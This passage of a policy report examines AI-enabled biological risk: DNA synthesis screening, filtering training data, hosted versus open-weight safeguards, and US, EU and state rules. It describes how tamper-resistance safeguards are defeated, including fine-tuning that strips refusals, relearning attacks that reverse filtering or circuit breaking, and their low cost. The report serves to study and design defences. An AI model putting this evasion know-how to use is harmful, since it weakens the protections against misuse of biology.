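Support for screening has not yet produced a law. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists gridlock in Congress and limits on US jurisdiction among the obstacles, and warns that industry could gain too much influence over the rules. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins suggests that the United States could spread screening abroad without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to the American market. This would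 have little effect on suppliers that don't want American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for cheap and easy access for legitimate customers, and for disclosures that don't reveal which suppliers have weak checks.

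If the 90% target applies only to companies that screen, then exactly meeting both targets would leave 28% of providers either not screening or failing the test (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Even an ambitious voluntary or national programme therefore leaves gaps. The share of dangerous orders that would succeed could differ from 28%, because companies differ in size and an attacker would not pick one at random. Screening also can't catch material that never passes through a commercial supplier, so Guerra calls screening necessary but not sufficient.

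### Equipment and remote laboratories

Similar checks could cover other purchases and services. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), recommends that sellers of benchtop DNA machines verify their customers and that the machines block dangerous sequences. It also recommends that biosafety rules apply to every laboratory according to its risk, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

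Controls on materials would be most useful if they were in place before automated laboratories became common, because these laboratories could spare novices much of the manual work. The controls would also cover a customer who runs an open model at home, whom no AI company can check.

### RAND's nine measures

RAND published a broader strategy in August 2026. It covers only attacks that would be at least about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic, and it focuses on preventing a release. Owens reports that its nine measures serve four purposes. The table pairs each purpose with an example from the strategy or from Guerra's article.

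| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Manage access to dangerous information | Tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse |
| Disrupt access to materials | Screening of DNA and RNA orders |
| Detect misuse early | Combining warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies |
| Deter attackers | Public health systems that can quickly contain an outbreak |

The measures overlap because attackers differ. RAND sorted them into six types, from individuals and small groups with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the United States. According to ScholarPeer, RAND concluded that a lack of information or materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually get both and has to be deterred. Ideologically driven groups are often easier to disrupt than to deter.

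Lone attackers pose a problem for anyone who wants to rely on physical controls alone. They are the people a chatbot might help most, and a lack of either information or materials could stop them. If open models supply the information, only materials controls are left to stop them, and the main one in the United States is still voluntary.

Warning signs are also easier to combine with hosted models. A DNA supplier may see one odd order and an AI company one odd conversation, and neither may mean much until someone connects them. Anthropic found its five cases of biological misuse because it could see what its users were doing. The developer of an open model normally can't see this, which Kapoor and colleagues list among the main differences between open and closed models.

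RAND wants limits on AI as well as physical controls. It supports tiered access to data and protection for some biological AI tools. Owens notes that Guerra worries more about open tools and data from universities than about those that drug companies already keep private.

ScholarPeer reports that the strategy's hardest measures need more than four years to build and that several are less effective if the United States acts alone. Guerra argues that cooperation with China is particularly important.

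### Resilience as deterrence

Unlike restrictions on AI models, better detection and treatment help against any outbreak, whatever its cause. In the earlier hypothetical example, there were 0.1 expected successful attacks in a decade without AI and 0.2 with it. Suppose natural outbreaks would also kill 500,000 people over that decade, and compare a policy that removes AI's entire contribution to attacks with one that cuts deaths from every outbreak by 10%.

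| Average deaths per successful attack | Lives saved by removing AI's contribution | Lives saved by better preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 52,000 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 250,000 |

Preparedness saves more lives than preventing attacks in the first row, but fewer in the second. So people who expect an attack to resemble a natural outbreak have good reason to put preparedness first, as Kaelber does. Those who fear something much worse than COVID-19 have more reason to support prevention as well, even if it inconveniences many scientists.

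Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that preparedness can also prevent attacks, by making adversaries doubt that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. They call this "deterrence by resilience". They recommend a national monitoring system that tests wastewater and uses genetic sequencing to look for any pathogen, including unknown ones, and a dedicated fund to keep the system running between emergencies. Better forensics would help investigators determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. Faster clinical trials and reserve manufacturing capacity would speed up vaccines and treatments.

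These abilities deter only attackers who know about them, so Guerra wants governments to demonstrate them by containing natural outbreaks quickly. Guerra's example is the fast-track funding of a vaccine for the Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Deterrence of this kind is most plausible for states, which have territory, leaders and interests to protect. It is much less plausible for someone who expects to die in the attack or wants to kill as many people as possible. Resilience would still limit deaths if such a person succeeded, but it would not stop the attempt.

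The Belfer report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also calls for federal rules for advanced AI models that pass set levels of computing power and biological ability, with safety tests before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards. It supports controls on high-risk biological data as well. To offset some of the cost to companies, it proposes tax credits, preference in government purchasing and limits on legal liability. Developers of open-weight models would find the monitoring requirement hard to meet because they can't see how people use the copies they download.

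## Which restrictions hold when models are released or copied

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, other people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use, filter requests or check accounts. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Supporters of data filtering say that a model trained on filtered data keeps such protection because it never learned the dangerous material. Researchers have tested this claim mainly by training filtered models and then trying to teach them the missing material.

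### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the model with the most heavily filtered data, they removed every document that their keyword list flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects close to biological weapons. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered one but above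 models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to undo each safeguard. Other teams had usually reversed changes to a finished model within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, so a business that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking could remove the safeguard by accident.

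This resistance is large compared with earlier safeguards but small in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a training run costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it. They treat this much training as roughly enough to reverse the filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues stress how well the models held up. On either reading, the cost alone would not stop a determined group.

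Filtering also failed as a safeguard when the models were given the information they needed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading a scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much less able to use the supplied text, but none of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks. The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing improvement, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

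O'Brien and colleagues play down the problem of information supplied to a model, because someone who can search for a document can also read it without the model. The trial by Zhang and colleagues partly supports this, since novices who all had the relevant paper gained nothing from AI on that set of tasks. But a beginner may not know what to search for, and a model with a search tool can choose the documents as well as explain them.

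### Tests on other models

Anthropic's 2025 experiment had a weaker result. With the filter that Chen and colleagues chose, a model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant loss on harmless tests. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the result is weak evidence about a more capable one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether later training would restore the knowledge.

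Filtering training data has so far worked better as models get larger, although larger models could in principle work around a filter by learning more from the text that remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering their training data to keep out medical knowledge. When individual words and short passages were removed, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth as much computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size. The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

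*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers were testing the removable modules that Anthropic and AE Studio have proposed for sensitive subjects. One 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. By switching modules on and off, the researchers could imitate five separately filtered models after a single training run. With a module removed, the model resisted relearning the subject about as well as a filtered model did. However, the relearning attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a better-resourced attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

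*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) found weaker protection from filtering alone. It also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed a fifth of the training text. The largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The study also tested suppressing medical knowledge throughout the original training, by periodically adjusting the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. This raised the figure about 20 times, to 2.1 million tokens, with little damage to general ability, but that is still only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

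The gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million probably has a lot to do with what each team measured. Predicting the next word of a medical article depends heavily on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly, while answering a question about a particular fact usually requires training on text that contains it. A developer that calls a filtered model tamper-resistant should therefore say which ability it tested.

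| Experiment | Largest model | Subject removed | Effect of filtering | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biological threats | Chance level on one version of the test | Resisted up to 300 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | CBRN weapons | A third of the advantage over guessing removed | Not tested |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Near chance on two medical exams | Ten times as resistant as a leading method for altering finished models |
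| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Several specialist subjects | Gap widened as models grew | Resisted a small attack |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Worse at medical text and questions | Reversed with 0.1 million tokens, or 2.1 million with active suppression |

Official and expert reviews have reached similarly qualified conclusions about filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific review, considers it promising for open-weight models but expensive at scale and prone to errors. It also finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but warns that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work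 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, still call protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

### Biological models without viral data

The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left some viral data out of training, and the models lost roughly the abilities one would expect. The open version of ESM3 became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, and according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusions made it worse at modeling viral sequences in general and at making predictions about human viruses. Its scores for mutations in those viruses' proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

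Nobody has published a version of Evo 2 trained on the same data with the viruses left in, so it is hard to say how much of this weakness came from excluding them. Maiwald and colleagues addressed this by training protein models in matched pairs, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore had a greater effect on viral predictions in the larger models, as in the language-model experiments.

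Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, though, and the models' predictions for some other families barely changed. A developer that reported only the average could give a false impression of what the filter had done. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once and used a single design, and their tests measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

Later training restored some of the ability Evo 2 was missing and nearly all of the ability the matched models had lost. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also concludes that such filtering slows or deters misuse rather than blocking it.

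Filtering a biological model's training data works only as long as the missing data are hard to obtain. Viral sequences are already public, so leaving them out of an open model only delays someone who wants to add them back. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, the models got worse mostly on those groups, which suggests that they did not easily infer the missing material from related viruses. This offers some support for the targeted controls on new data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

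### Why deployment limits end at the download

Request filters and account checks run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights. The copy does keep the model's trained refusals, but fine-tuning can cheaply remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that attempts to remove the dangerous knowledge itself after training have also done poorly, because developers find it very hard to take out what a model has already learned.

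A developer can correct its safeguards' mistakes while it controls the model, but it can't make those corrections to copies that other people have already downloaded. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier designed to detect dangerous questions about nuclear technology. It caught deliberately harmful requests from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know the company had switched it on. It also flagged conversations about the news, which a further step correctly identified as harmless by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

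Hosted safeguards have improved, but they still sometimes fail. When the developer of an open model finds a failure, it can only publish a new version and hope people stop using the old one.

Many biological models are released for download without first being hosted by their developers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a proposal from NTI under which developers would keep risky biological tools on their own servers and check users according to the level of risk. The academic who wrote the commentary sits on promotion committees and supports the idea, but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Promotion committees have only recently begun to reward open software, and most would give no credit for a restricted release. A research grant also may not cover the cost of hosting a tool for years. Deployment limits therefore suit large AI companies much better than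 the universities that build many of the specialist tools.

### How long a hosted limit lasts

Even perfect security on a hosted model protects the public only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues used estimates from 2024 to put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. By October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues described the gap as "a few months".

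Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are consistent with open-weight models trailing closed models by about half a year. The best open-weight model in November 2026, taking a text-only version of the test, slightly beat GPT-5.5's score from April. The lag is longer on World-Class Biology.

If open models trail hosted ones by six months and their developers add no safeguards, restricting a new ability in a hosted model limits access to that ability for only six months. This delay can still give a government time to test the model and warn DNA suppliers, and give vaccine researchers a head start. But a company that says its safeguards prevent misuse would be overstating their effect, since they only delay it.

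Abilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights, so securing them doesn't prevent it. Account checks and usage limits can make large-scale copying harder, because the developer needs a great many outputs. Benchmark scores alone can't show how much distillation has narrowed the gap between developers, since a rival could reach the same score by training its model independently.

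Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, seems to pass on mainly the knowledge that appears in those outputs. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed a subject in one model and then trained a new model from scratch on its outputs. The new model matched one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work used models of no more than 500 million parameters. Still, the result suggests that a rival would get little weapons information by distilling a hosted model that consistently withholds it.

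The rival would still get much of the original model's skill in reasoning about ordinary biology, and could combine it with unfiltered scientific papers in its own training set. Data filtering by the original company wouldn't prevent this either, because the new model's knowledge of weapons depends largely on the choices of the company that trains it.

### Four situations compared

The table compares filtering a language model's training data with the deployment safeguards AI companies use, assuming the developer has applied each of them competently.

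| Situation | Filtering the training data | Limits on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Removes specialised knowledge for everyone, including legitimate scientists | Can distinguish between users, and the company can correct errors, but some misuse gets through |
| Open release | Gaps remain in every copy until someone trains the model on the missing material | Filters and account checks are gone, and users can remove refusals |
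| Stolen weights | Same as an open release if the stolen version was filtered, and no help if it wasn't | No help after the theft, though good security can prevent it |
| Model with web search | Little help if the missing information is online and the tool finds it | A host can screen searches and answers, but nobody screens a privately run model |

Filtering works better than deployment limits when the developer loses control of the model, but deployment limits work better when the developer keeps control and the information is easy to find. Neither works well for an open model with a search tool. Protection then depends on what is online, how much the user can do with it, and the controls on materials that Guerra and others recommend.

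The two sides of the filtering debate often have different models in mind. Anthropic's complaint that filtering is a blunt instrument concerns a hosted product, where the same model has to serve a hospital and an anonymous user. EleutherAI argues for filtering mostly in models it intends to release openly. A company could accept both arguments and filter its open models more strictly than its hosted ones.

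That policy does not protect against stolen weights. The most capable models are the most likely targets for theft, and under this policy they would also be the ones that contained the dangerous knowledge. Removable modules could help, but only if the company stored the sensitive ones separately, because a thief who took the complete file would get every module. O'Brien and colleagues suggest hosting a model with filtered weights and giving vetted users a separate library. That could also help, but only if the thief didn't reach the library too.

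### Combining the limits

Refusal training and data filtering fail for different reasons, so using both is worth more than perfecting either. Filtering out scientific knowledge also seems compatible with refusal training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models that had never learned medicine were better than unfiltered ones at learning to refuse medical questions. Some researchers had worried that filtered models would know too little to recognise the dangerous requests they should refuse.

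A developer planning an open release has to filter the training data before training, because no later method removes knowledge as durably. It could then offer the model on its own servers for some months, look for misuse, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats this kind of staged release as an open research problem.

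Tests before release should also allow for what users might add to a model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators should account for plausible gains from additional biological data. For a filtered model, this means estimating what it could do after further training and with a search tool, since an attacker has no reason to leave the original version unchanged.

Filtering one open model achieves little if a similar unfiltered model is available, since an attacker would use the unfiltered one. This reasoning applies Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test to safeguards. The value of filtering therefore rises with the share of leading open-weight developers who do it, and a single developer who doesn't can cancel most of the benefit. Outsiders can't currently measure that share because companies disclose little about their filtering.

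### The experiment that would decide how far filtering works

The largest published tests of filtering used models with 5 to 7 billion parameters, and the biggest models in the biothreat experiment scored only about 50% on its standard test even without a filter. Leading models are far more capable. They can reason at length and run their own searches, which might let them work out facts that no document in their training set stated. Filtering has had stronger effects in larger models, which is encouraging, but researchers have measured this trend mainly by how well models predict text, and at sizes where such reasoning is weak.

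For a convincing test, a leading AI company would need to train two frontier-scale models that were identical except that weapons-related biology had been filtered from one model's training data. A government institute could then compare the models in four ways.

- **Knowledge.** How far apart are the two models on questions about dangerous biology, including laboratory troubleshooting, and on ordinary biology and medicine?
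- **Inference.** Does the gap shrink when both models have a long time to reason?
- **Recovery.** How much further training does the filtered model need to catch up, at budgets ranging from a few hundred dollars to several million?
- **Use.** How much does each model help novices with harmless laboratory tasks, with and without web search?

The recovery test's result can be compared with the cost of training a similar model from scratch. If closing the gap cost as much, filtering would give an open release as much protection as it can. If it cost a few thousand dollars, filtering would mainly deter people with little money or skill, and that group may be shrinking as coding agents do more of the technical work. The inference test matters for hosted models too. If a filtered model could infer the missing facts, companies would have removed useful biology from their products and still need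 every deployment safeguard they have now.

The main obstacle to the comparison is the cost of a second frontier-scale training run. A company that used Roland and colleagues' removable modules could approximate the comparison almost for free by testing the same model with its virology module on and off. It could check the approximation with properly filtered pairs of smaller models, for which a second training run is affordable. The company might have to keep the results on dangerous questions confidential, but it could publish the size of the gap and the approximate cost of closing it without showing anyone how to do so.

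## What governments have required

No government requires a company to run that experiment, or to filter weapons-related biology out of a language model's training data. Governments have mostly asked developers to disclose what they know about their models, and much of that disclosure is voluntary. US policy matters most, because American companies build the leading hosted models, and that policy has changed direction more than once since 2023.

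### Federal policy since 2023

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. It required companies developing dual-use foundation models to report to the Commerce Department their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in adversarial tests. Until the government issued guidance on those tests, companies had to include any results on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state groups.

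The order's interim thresholds required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and on any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³, a thousandth as many. The order gave officials information about dangerous models but no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

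The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed biosecurity mainly through controls on materials. It called for institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Franz notes that the plan treats screening as a critical safeguard. The plan also gave the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a leading role in testing models for national security risks, including biological ones, but encouraged open-weight releases. This combination is close to the position of those who would restrict materials rather than models.

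Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process.

1. **Testing.** Agencies develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber abilities.
2. **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
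3. **Access.** A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Developers don't have to take part. The order also rules out using this process to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

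The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. A developer might also rush a model to market instead of waiting, according to deBlanc-Knowles in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of expert reactions (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026).

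Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House met its August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test could show attackers which abilities to look for. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, act as assessors.

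The order's text doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model could be excellent at troubleshooting dangerous biology and still fall outside the designation because it was mediocre at hacking. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* quotes Theo Bearman, their colleague at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants the government to count CBRN abilities as well. Bearman argues that officials may otherwise not see those risks before they materialise.

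CAISI offers a separate way to test AI models' biological abilities. Its parent agency, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every leading company or provide for public reporting. DeBlanc-Knowles worries that companies will now be unsure which agency to approach.

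On September 29, 2026, the White House added another voluntary measure, an AI safety accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight of risks including biosecurity. Panjabi points out that it largely leaves companies to decide what these safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

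### Bills before Congress

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make some of these promises compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting model weights and deciding on releases, and to undergo a yearly independent audit (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

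The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps create weapons and could thereby cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

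Senators were negotiating their own bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. It would also create a "duty of care". In the version described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

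In response to that plan, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards that the government would write and a national minimum that states could exceed. Their worry about losing state laws is justified if the federal replacement is weaker, because state laws are the main binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk.

OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules that would include independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The company supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent evaluators, as well as three bills on biology: the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act (Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi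 présentés au Congrès américain* (2026)). Judging by their titles, the first two biology bills are more about organising biological data than keeping it out of training sets.

On materials, the leading bill is still S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would require DNA suppliers to carry out screening, undergo audits, and support checks for dangerous orders that a customer has split between companies. Penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Panjabi wrote in October that the bill had not moved since January. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends.

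### The European Union, two states and Britain

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the revoked American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-weight models are not exempt.

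A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It names CBRN weapons as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, including the risk that a model makes such weapons easier for malicious people to develop or obtain. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, with a short extension in some cases. If a model contributes to a death, they have ten days to make a first report.

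Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the law. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if it could contribute to more than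 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident.

SB 53 excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The law therefore adopts the internet baseline, but leaves open whether collecting and explaining public information counts as help. If a company argued that every fact its model gave was available elsewhere, a prosecutor could concede this but answer that the model's diagnosis of a user's failed experiment wasn't publicly available.

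Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own published framework. An alarming test result isn't by itself an incident under the law. The five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in September 2026 probably weren't incidents either, since the company reported no resulting injuries. Bettelheim and Owens write that two of them involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, meaning experiments that enhance a pathogen to study it.

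New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that prohibition in the amended version, so New York, like California, has no direct way to block a dangerous release.

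Britain relies on expertise instead of legal duties. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models for chemical, biological and other risks, often before release, but it needs the developers' agreement. *The UK announces a new AI biosecurity lab* (Lloyd, November 2026) reported plans for a laboratory that could help detect biological threats earlier and speed up medical research. Better detection would help with threats from any source, but it wouldn't give officials any power over developers.

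### Where the rules apply

The table groups these measures by the point at which they act, and includes two from earlier sections for comparison.

| Point of action | Measure | Status, December 2026 | CBRN content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | US policy on high-risk life sciences research | In force | Covers dangerous experiments, but purely computational work only if a foreign party of concern is involved |
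| Data | Biosecurity Data Levels | Proposal | Would control access to new data on dangerous viruses |
| Training | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Required reports on training and biological weapons tests |
| Training and deployment | EU AI Act and code of practice | Law in force, code voluntary | Risk assessment and report to the AI Office |
| Deployment | California's SB 53 | In force | Published framework and summary of risk assessments |
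| Deployment | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |
| Deployment | Executive Order 14409 | In force, participation voluntary | None; the test is for cyber abilities |
| Deployment | White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls on risks including biosecurity |
| Deployment | UK model testing | Voluntary | Tests of chemical and biological abilities |
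| Deployment | FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Audits and an emergency power to suspend models |
| Materials | AI Action Plan | Policy statement | DNA screening for federally funded institutions |
| Materials | S. 3741 | Pending in the Senate | Compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers |

None of the measures in force sets a general legal limit on using biology or weapons-related text to train a model. The EU code comes closest for language models, since it lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard, but a developer can choose others. Older export controls and laws on classified nuclear information still restrict some material, whatever a developer plans to do with it, but they don't cover the published biology papers that most concern supporters of filtering.

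The policy on high-risk research can stop some dangerous experiments. This indirectly limits what future biological models can learn, because the data from those experiments will not exist.

### An open release in December 2026

Suppose a US company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to publish its weights in December 2026. In the company's own laboratory trial, 25% of novices using the model complete a set of harmless but relevant tasks, compared with 5% of those using only the internet.

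No federal law requires the company to tell anyone about this result. It could ask the NSA whether the model is covered, but that designation depends on cyber abilities. It could also take the result to CAISI or share the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, but no federal or British rule on advanced models requires it to do either.

In California, SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model, though the summary can omit details that would endanger public safety. The company must also follow its own framework. If it has promised there not to publish the weights of a model that substantially helps novices, publishing them is a violation and could bring a fine. If the framework permits the release, the attorney general has a much weaker case. SB 53 therefore makes voluntary thresholds enforceable but lets each company choose its own,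 which gives companies a reason to write frameworks that sound cautious but commit them to very little.

If the company offers the model in the EU, it faces the strictest duties there. It would have told the Commission about the model before or during training, and the AI Office would receive a report that included the CBRN assessment. A signatory would have promised not to proceed if it judged the risk unacceptable under its own criteria. The Commission could also demand safeguards or restrict the model if it found a serious risk.

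The Commission would need to act before the release, though, because a later withdrawal order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have the same limitation. Officials might also struggle to show that the danger was "imminent" if their only evidence was a trial with harmless tasks.

The US government can sometimes stop a company even without a licensing system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The government might therefore be able to stop the hypothetical release, but the company would not know in advance what result would lead to an order, and the public couldn't count on the government to issue one.

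Smaller developers and specialist models have fewer duties. The next table assumes that each developer offers its model in both California and the EU.

| Hypothetical developer | Training operations | Annual revenue | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company above | 2 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | Framework, risk summary and incident reports | Full systemic-risk duties |
| Start-up with an equally large model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | Basic information about the model and incident reports | Full systemic-risk duties |
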